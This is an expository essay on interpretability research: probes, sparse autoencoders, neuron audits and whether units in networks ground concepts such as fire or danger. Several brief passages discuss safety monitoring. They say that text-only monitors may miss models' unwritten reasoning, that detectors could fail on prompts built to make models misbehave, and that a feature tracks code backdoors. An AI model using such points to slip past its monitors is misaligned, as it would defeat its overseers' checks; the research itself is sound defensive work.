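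The same unit provides 0.63 of a possible 0.97 bits about whether a scene contains *a fire or a sunset*. This removes 65% of the uncertainty, compared with 29% for fire alone. As with the thermostat and its current, the less appealing description, "fire or sunset", fits better. The disjunction problem in Dretske's theory therefore remains here.

### Base rates

A fire unit that is never active would be correct on 900 of the 1,000 scenes, an accuracy of 90%, but its mutual information with fire would be zero. Accuracy is misleading here because fires are rare, as are most categories that anyone would want to monitor.

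Rarity can also make a useful signal look bad. Suppose Millikan's beavers give nine false alarms for every real one, and danger is present 1% of the time and always prompts a slap. The slaps still remove 42% of the uncertainty about danger, mostly because the absence of a slap rules danger out. Mutual information is therefore a fairer measure of a danger unit with many false alarms than a count of those alarms would be, although it doesn't account for the harm of missing a real danger.

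*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring how well a description matches a unit. One common method is to show people the inputs on which a unit is most active and ask whether the description fits. If a unit is active only for dogs and cats, "animal" scores as well as the correct description, "pet", because both fit every picture shown. The test leaves out pictures of other animals, such as bears and flamingos, for which the unit is inactive.

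They tested each score by randomly deleting half of a category's correct labels, and separately by adding random false labels until the total doubled. A trustworthy score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores did, including ordinary correlation and the overlap between the inputs that activate the unit and the inputs that have the label. Most failures occurred when categories were rare. This matters especially for extracted features, because sparse autoencoders are trained to make each feature active only rarely.

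Mutual information was not among the 18 scores, but it falls in both tests on the invented scenes. A unit that detects fire perfectly would score 0.47 bits with the correct labels, 0.19 bits with half of those labels missing, and 0.27 bits with twice as many labels.

### Trying the unit somewhere else

A test with no sunsets would have missed the unit's response to them. The remedy is to test on environments that played no part in choosing the unit or its label. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which proposes a method for finding directions in language models, uses a strict version of this test. In the training data, the environment strongly predicts the label. The experimenters then weaken, remove or reverse that link, while keeping the proportion of each label the same. For fire, the training pictures might show nearly all the fires at night and nearly everything else by day, and the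 hardest test would reverse this pattern. A direction that tracked darkness would then do worse than guessing.

Failure in a new environment may mean that the network no longer represents the category, or that it represents the category differently there. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) separated these possibilities for *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a category from a network's internal activity. Here the category was whether a language model's answer was correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the probe's training and test data came from the same source, but the separation mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained and tested on each source separately could still perform well. The information was therefore still present, but its relation to the model's internal activity had changed, especially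 for longer answers.

An engineer using a single fixed probe would have seen only the failure. The result is evidence against relying on one probe in every setting, but only weak evidence against the model's own connection to the category. A single neuron can mislead in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that one neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to encode different things in different collections of text.

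### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is a trained model, so its success may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Since the tags were arbitrary, a probe could succeed only by memorising them word by word.

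| Probe | Real parts of speech | Arbitrary tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (one weighted sum per tag) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the small neural network learned the nonsense task almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its *selectivity*. When they shrank the small network's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

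Selectivity can also change how researchers rank a network's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which a probe can use to memorise tags.

Performance on the control task's arbitrary tags depends on the network as well as the probe, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it compared. A low selectivity score may therefore mean that the network makes individual words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

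If a probe has to be large before it can read "fire" from a network, the probe may be supplying most of the answer. A probe is like a key for translating a text. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary encyclopaedia, full of detail and written in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. A short text in both Linear A and English could make the whole encyclopaedia readable. If the encyclopaedia were random marks instead, a key could still turn it into true statements about the world, but the key would have to contain nearly all the information.

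### Searching thousands of units

A researcher who tests enough units will find one that matches fire by chance. With 2,304 neurons and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 115 would pass the test even if none had anything to do with fire. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, used records of emergency patients to search the neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They ranked the neurons by their mutual information with each type of diagnosis. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the pair of neuron and diagnosis that best combined a high rank with a response specific to that diagnosis. After correcting for all the pairs searched, they found that the chosen pair was significant in two of the four tasks. In one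 of the other two, the neuron carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the model, but the corrected p-value was 1.00. A top rank is weak evidence because some neuron has to come first in any ranking.

The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it can discard real matches when there are many candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead limits the expected proportion of false matches among those a researcher accepts. The method gives every extracted feature a decoy that has the same statistical relations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. To be accepted, a feature has to outperform the decoys. The paper says this would let researchers report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so any one list of 129 could contain more.

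### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of neural networks has the same weakness in a worse form. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. The experimenters passed 300 film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT and looked for internal activity that matched whether a review was positive. They found nominally significant correlations, and a simple probe did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random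 network still passes on much of its input. For example, the random layers produce different vectors for a review that contains the word "terrible" than for one that doesn't.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random copies of the same design. If B is the number of random copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

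Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network. With 100 copies and 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly outperformed guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, though the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on random networks.

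In a third experiment, which is closer to grounding, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small language model, Pythia-160m, as it processed the places' names. The model's token vectors, before any layer had acted on them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in position. After they had passed through layers with random weights, they accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. If the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have attributed to the trained layers geographic information that was already in the token vectors. But the token vectors were also learned in training, so the test shows where the information was, not that the model had learned no geography.

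In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, across a wide range of model sizes. In many settings, the extracted features received automatic interpretability ratings similar to those of features from trained networks. A feature that someone can plausibly label "fire" could therefore come from a network that has learned nothing about fire.

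On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a random network's states are not grounded, however well a probe can read them, because training did not select those states, as with Swamp LLM.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own comparison with random networks "a low bar". It says the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same recordings equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help. For example, if every cat in the data is black, adding another thousand black cats won't show whether the network is sorting by colour or by animal.

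### Gavagai

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave an extreme example of this difficulty. A linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist will naturally write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "food", "there will be a storm tonight" or "undetached rabbit part".

Correlation can show whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a storm, because over enough rabbit sightings and evenings, the word will predict one better than the other. Rabbits are also easy to separate from food, since meals often contain no rabbit. Relations between words can help too. In Armstrong's version, "gavagai" might mean either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" is suspected to mean fur. If "snark" nearly always accompanies "gavagai", then "gavagai" is more likely to mean a rabbit.

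"Undetached rabbit part" is different, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one, and vice versa. In a table of scenes, the two labels would be marked yes in the same rows, so any score calculated from the table, including mutual information, must be identical for both. The same applies to a unit for fire and one for an undetached part of a fire, and to Putnam's two liquids as long as all the scenes come from Earth, where "water" and "water or XYZ" apply to the same scenes.

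Armstrong answers that two meanings are synonyms for practical purposes if no test can separate them in any environment the speaker would normally meet. A very strange environment might separate them, but then nobody could say whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or had just extended the word to a new case. He adds that the speaker's brain may have separate internal variables for "part" and "undetached", and that one could check whether these become active along with the variable for "gavagai".

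This answer is good enough for an engineer, who loses nothing by treating a fire and its undetached parts as the same hazard. It doesn't refute Quine, because someone would first have to establish which variable stands for "part", and the same doubt would arise about that variable. The answer also concerns prediction by an outsider. Armstrong gives the example of a person who feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer could treat this combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, although the person has no such symbol. Similarly, a direction that someone assembled from many neurons might predict fire without functioning as a single quantity in the network.

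### A forecast about text models

In the same 2020 post, Armstrong used his view of grounding to predict that the successors of the GPT models would level off at or near the best human ability. He thought that the symbols of GPT-3, then a new language model trained on text, were almost certainly ungrounded. He considered whether writing like a human requires a full understanding of physics, biology and other sciences, or only a simpler model of how people write. The success of the GPT models favoured the second hypothesis, since they were plainly not simulating people from the electrons up.

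Armstrong reasoned that a model which succeeds with the simpler method has no pressure to develop the fuller one. It would do so only if the fuller method were significantly better and each step towards it improved on what the model already had. He thought the first condition might be met but the second was very unlikely. He proposed giving a model all the physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it could produce the theory of relativity. He would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did.

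In mathematics, models have not levelled off at human ability. During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Either the systems' symbols are grounded, or a system can exceed human ability in mathematics without grounded symbols. The results are consistent with both. They are also an imperfect test of the prediction, because developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, as well as on text. Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning as a possible source of pressure, but he doubted that a path to the fuller model existed.

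The second explanation is possible, because a proof needs no contact with anything outside the symbols. A program that has never received a picture can check each step, and the result holds in every environment. Whether a unit matches the category "fire" does depend on the environment, and a system that can prove theorems about heat flow could still have a "fire" unit that is active for sunsets. Testing that unit requires correctly labeled scenes with and without fires.

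## Observation: what neurons and extracted features respond to

To test whether a unit stands for fire, researchers first need a candidate, which they usually find by looking at what makes a network's units active. *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives a reason to start with neurons. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so a single neuron's value might serve as a meaningful variable for the next layer. Researchers found many interpretable neurons in image networks in the 2010s, had largely given up on neurons in language models by 2023, and began returning to them in 2026.

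### Readable neurons in image networks

*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, replaced impressions with a count. The team had a large set of photographs in which people had marked which dots showed a car, grass, something red and so on. The neurons they studied produce a separate value for each part of a picture. The team could therefore highlight the places where a neuron was most active (the top 0.5% of its values) and compare them with the places that carried each label:

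overlap score = (area both highlighted and labelled) / (area highlighted, labelled or both)

Suppose a neuron highlights 4,000 dots across all the photographs, people labelled 6,000 dots as fire, and 2,000 dots are in both groups. The two groups together cover 8,000 dots, so the score is 2,000 / 8,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a label if the score was above 0.04. If the highlighted and labelled areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their dots, so a "fire detector" could miss most of the fire and be active mostly elsewhere.

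According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *How to understand "individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space"?*, random directions, which are mixtures of neurons, "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate" than single neurons. The passage adds that Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found the same, while an earlier team had seen no difference.

Some neurons, called polysemantic, fit no single label. A well-known example in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

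In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in CLIP that responded to several forms of one idea. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and a picture of the written word "spider". CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it is not surprising that one neuron responds to both words and images. But this means that a written word can have the same effect as the thing it names. When the team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A neuron that responded to fire in this way might well respond to a "FIRE EXIT" sign when there is no fire.

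Language models looked much less readable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from Anthropic, rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project at OpenAI used one language model to describe another's neurons, and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion from them.

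### Superposition

Most researchers concluded that *superposition*, one explanation of the polysemanticity observed in neurons, was the right one. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with neurons 1 and 2 together meaning "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this example stores no more concepts than it has neurons, but four neurons form six pairs.

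| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sunset | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cliff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kettle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Peanuts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron in this invented network responds to three unrelated things. A neuron in the next layer can nevertheless pick out fire by computing

max(0, A + B − 1)

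which is 1 for fire and 0 for each of the other five. A thousand neurons would have 499,500 pairs.

The scheme fails when several concepts are present at once. A scene with a fire and some water gives 1, 1, 1, 1. So does a sunset over a cliff, and the next layer would register a fire in both. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time. That is plausible for text, where a given sentence mentions very few of the possible concepts.

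Cammarata disputes the evidence that made the idea popular. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They inferred that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. It was the only such circuit they showed, and he knows of no other published example.

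Cammarata also retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular cars in larger networks. On the superposition account, smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in the same neuron.

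This is good evidence that the cat-and-car neuron isn't typical, at least in image networks. It doesn't show that superposition never happens, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Both accounts predict that a neuron responding only to fire would be hard to find in a small network. Superposition predicts a neuron that responds to both fire and peanuts, while the other account predicts one that responds to anything that glows.

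### How a sparse autoencoder separates a mixture

Researchers who accepted superposition needed a way to undo it, and the sparse autoencoder became the standard one. It starts from many recordings of a layer's activity. Each recording is a vector **x**, with one number per neuron or vector component. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the first step as

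**f** = g(W(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Here W is a table of weights, **b** and **c** are constants, and g is usually the function that replaces negative totals with zero. The result **f** has one value for each entry in the dictionary, and the dictionary may have many times more entries than the recording has numbers. In the second step, the autoencoder rebuilds the recording by adding up the entries, each a fixed direction **d**, in those amounts:

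**x̂** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

In a common version, training adjusts the weights and the entries to make the following cost small:

cost = (squared difference between **x** and **x̂**) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, and the researcher sets λ to decide how heavily.

In the four-neuron example, a picture of a fire gives the recording (1, 1, 0, 0). A dictionary with separate entries for neurons A and B would rebuild this perfectly by using each entry at strength 1, for a total of 2. Another dictionary might have a single entry that points equally along A and B. If every entry has length 1, this entry is about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and it rebuilds the recording at a strength of about 1.41. Both dictionaries are accurate, but training favours the second because its lower total strength gives a smaller penalty.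 The autoencoder finds the fire combination without any information about fire, because A and B often rise together.

The recording (1, 1, 1, 1) is not enough for the method to determine which pair was in the picture. Fire plus water, sunset plus cliff, and kettle plus peanuts all rebuild it exactly, with two features each.

In real models, the method found features that seemed to respond to the same subject in many forms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a blog post about that work, the features were active across languages and in both text and images, and features for related subjects lay close together, so the bridge feature was near those for other things in San Francisco and California.

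### Problems with extracted features

Arora and colleagues list two faults that still leave extracted features polysemantic, *absorption* and *splitting*. Absorption results from the penalty on total activation strength. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for fire and candles, and a lit candle produces both at strength 1. A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction would need a total strength of 2. If the candle entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can represent both by itself at a strength of 1.41. Training will favour this lower total. The entry labelled "fire" will then be active for bonfires and house fires but inactive for lit candles, because the candle entry has absorbed the fire direction in those cases.

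The standard documented case concerns spelling. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found features that were active for words beginning with a given letter, except for a few words that had features of their own. An engineer who relied on the fire feature would think the model had failed to detect fire wherever such a gap occurred, even though the model's own fire direction was active throughout. The gaps are also hard to find by inspecting the inputs that activate the feature, because those inputs all look right.

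How finely features split depends on how many entries the researcher allows in the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same network had three, each for a different kind of base64 text. Similarly, a "fire" feature in a small dictionary could split into "wildfire", "candle" and "gas hob" in a larger one, with no general fire feature left. The two dictionaries could both be right, so whether the network has a unit for fire depends partly on the dictionary, and a label that fits a feature in one dictionary may not fit any feature in another.

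A dictionary also leaves things out. One way to test how much is to replace a layer's real activity with the rebuilt version and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought papers had hidden this by reporting the loss (the model's prediction error) on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. His estimate relied on extrapolation and is now two years old, but the rebuilt version could still lack the part of the fire signal that matters.

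*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted at Stanford, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and controlling concepts in language models. Heap and colleagues found readable features even in networks with random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same criticism of several other methods, including some that rely on causal analysis.

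### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues asked whether neurons had ever been compared fairly with extracted features. Earlier work had often examined a layer's output, in which each number is a weighted sum of the values of all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons' values before they were weighted and summed.

Their main test was whether a model continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, by their estimated influence on that choice, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average values. If the model still prefers "are" as strongly as before, the neurons they kept are enough for the task. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient. Using the values before mixing made the set of neurons needed about 100 times smaller, and a better way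 of estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For every group except "state", changing the group's values shifted the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

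The group labels describe individual neurons only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". These neurons contribute to a sensible chain of steps, but interpreting any one of them as "Dallas" or "Austin" would often be wrong. The other 234 neurons also had an effect, and their descriptions were less tidy.

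Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, then counted readable neurons in recent language models. Unlike the simple neurons described earlier, these can take strongly negative values as well as strongly positive ones. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through a function that is close to zero for most negative sums, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The same neuron may be strongly positive for one subject and strongly negative for another, so Cammarata treats its positive and negative sides as separate *poles*.

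Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in much larger models.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend step by step to related inputs. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to two unrelated things. His explanation of why the neuron responds to both is convincing, but such a neuron may be an unreliable signal, because a chain of reasonable steps can end far from where it started. For example, a neuron that had spread from fire to smoke, and from smoke to cigarettes, would not reliably indicate fire.

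*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether neurons are sparse, have few functions, and are predictable. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model, in which many neurons belong to separate groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activity for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

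To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it on each occasion and which later neurons used its value. They then grouped occasions with similar patterns into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects greatly outweighed those of the others. But the researchers report that some neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

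The last test was whether a written description could predict a neuron's activity. AI agents described each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's value at each token well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off, and write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

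The third result is the most impressive, because a vague description would not help much in writing a record-breaking passage. The first is weaker than it sounds, because a random passage is very unlikely to be a near miss. The description "fire" would pass the test even if the neuron also responded to sunsets.

### What a neuron adds to the model's vector

All these audits depend on what counts as one job, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, proposed looking at the other end of the neuron. In a transformer, a neuron affects the rest of the model by adding something to the token's running vector. What it adds is always a multiple of the same vector:

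contribution = h × **w**

Here h is the neuron's current value, and **w** is a list of weights fixed once training ends. Very different inputs can make h large, but the neuron can only change the running vector along one line.

To read **w**, Shone and Dunlap used the *J-lens*, which translates a model's internal vectors into the words they make more likely. It calculates how a small change at an intermediate layer would affect what comes later, then averages the result over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards those values. Any conclusion about what a neuron adds therefore also depends on the quality of the lens.

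Shone and Dunlap's main example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely for two questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Anyone looking only at these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automatic description based on what activates it doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears directly on superposition because **w** is fixed, so a neuron that stood for both fire and peanuts would have to push towards both every time it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted concept.

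Judging the same kind of neuron by its inputs gives a very different result. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected the passages that most strongly activated individual neurons, used language models to break the possible reasons into single conditions, and grouped the conditions by similarity. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Predictions from their refined descriptions correlated with the neurons' real activity at only 0.39 to 0.66, so even several descriptions per neuron left much of that activity unexplained.

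These results are compatible because a neuron can respond to several triggers and add the same content for each. Liu and colleagues counted distinct triggers, which may be related, while Shone and Dunlap looked for unrelated contents in what a neuron adds.

A neuron's output is the better guide to what it does inside the model, since later layers receive only that output, but it is a worse guide to what the neuron stands for in the world. The password tool and the evangelist share only a name, so the "John" neuron has a single function only if that function concerns a *word*. Judged by output alone, a neuron that made "fire" more likely both in stories about burning houses and in stories about angry managers would also count as having a single function, even though it would be useless for detecting fires. The standard from Barez and colleagues avoids this problem by checking both a unit's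 inputs and its effects.

### Thresholds, texts and older networks

Cammarata says his 90% figure is rough. The share of single-job neurons depends on the activity threshold used to count a response. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He found that lowering the threshold mostly adds related subjects rather than arbitrary ones. Even so, an engineer who used this neuron to trigger an alarm would have to choose a threshold, and that choice would determine whether the neuron stood for the Titanic alone or for an era of technology.

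Counts of how many neurons matter are just as flexible. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore proportionally sparser but have far more neurons to interpret.

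In Goodfire's own model, Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts but left untouched another expert that handles every token. inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the total and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them were ranked together.

The choice of texts also matters. Shone and Dunlap list the earlier finding that one neuron in BERT seemed to encode different things in different collections of text as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the same worry about Goodfire's results, and asks how the descriptions would hold up on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to make it misbehave. A danger unit that works on ordinary web text but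 fails on malicious prompts would fail in the cases that matter most. The post also sensibly suggests that an explanation of a model's internals should at least give more information than reading the prompt does.

Some networks seem easier to interpret through units other than neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, studied AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. They compared its most important neurons with its most important *principal components*, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The components accounted for more of the network's activity and strongly affected its behaviour, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret.

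This is evidence against relying on individual neurons, but it doesn't support superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so the result shows only that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons. It also fits Cammarata's view that older image networks had architectural problems. Arora and colleagues likewise suspect that recent designs, with gates and experts, encourage sparse neurons. Whether a network has readable neurons may depend largely on its design, in which case the 2023 and 2026 audits could both be right about the models they examined.

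### Documented units for fire, water and danger

Water is the best-documented example of something that image neurons respond to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Bolei Zhou and colleagues examined a network that had learned to classify photographs by type of place, such as kitchen or coast, without being given labels for objects. People looked at the image regions that most strongly activated its deeper neurons and identified several neurons that responded to water, and others that responded to the sea, rivers, swimming pools and waterfalls.

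These neurons respond to how water looks in a landscape. Training required them to distinguish coasts from deserts, but would not have penalised them for responding to a lake of another clear liquid. They also distinguish water by the kind of scene it helps identify, such as a swimming pool or a waterfall, even though the substance is the same.

The closest thing to a fire neuron in the same study is one for fireplaces. A fireplace helps identify a living room whether or not it is lit, so a neuron trained on this task need not depend on flames. Fire is the least documented of the three categories. The large audits of language models report how many neurons someone could describe and give a few individual examples, such as the Titanic and Colorado neurons, but none of the well-known examples is for fire. The audits' tests suggest that a fire neuron should be active for the burning curtains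 and inactive for the sacked manager, and that its output should make words about burning more likely even where the word "fire" would not fit.

A neuron's activity can depend on general properties of the surrounding text rather than on particular words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One distinguishes American English from British and other Commonwealth English. If a first-layer neuron can track something as diffuse as a dialect, a larger model should be able to track whether a building is on fire in a story.

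Researchers have gone further with units that respond to danger, partly because they want to use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to serve as detectors of harmful text. They selected them by looking at the passages that activated each neuron, its automatically generated description, and what the J-lens showed it adding. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that they track more than the presence of certain words.

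These units still track a kind of text, and harmful text is different from danger. A polite request for instructions to make a nerve agent is harmful text but doesn't endanger the person reading it, while a notice about thin ice describes a danger and is harmless. A neuron could therefore be excellent at detecting harmful text and useless for detecting danger, or the reverse.

The demand for such detectors is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models into parts and towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss problems that their internal activity could reveal.

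*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes an extracted feature that is active both for computer code containing a backdoor, a concealed way into a system, and for photographs of devices with hidden cameras. Neither shared wording nor shared appearance can explain both responses. The feature seems to track hidden means of access or spying, a category wider than "backdoor" and much narrower than "danger". It is a fair example of what Coelho Mollo and Millière meant by contents that may match no human word.

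The best candidate for a unit that tracks dangerous situations is the "afraid" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), from Anthropic, derived it from the model's activity on stories about frightened characters. The researchers then gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a common painkiller, and varied only the dose. The model's activity along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose approached a lethal level. The message didn't mention fear or danger, so the activity must have depended on what that amount of the drug would do to a person. The overdose endangered the user, so the direction isn't confined to threats to the model itself. But the model had only the user's message to go on, and a joke about swallowing the whole bottle could produce the same activity as a real emergency.

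## Comparison: other networks and human concepts

A unit for fire in one network might be one that any network would learn from the same data, or an accident of one training run. Researchers can find out by retraining the network from different random starting weights and checking whether a similar unit appears. They can also compare networks trained on different material, such as text and photographs, and compare a network's categories with people's.

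### Neurons across five versions of GPT-2

Because a neuron's position carries no information, researchers match neurons by what they respond to. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran the same 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. For every neuron in the first version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most strongly, then averaged the four correlations.

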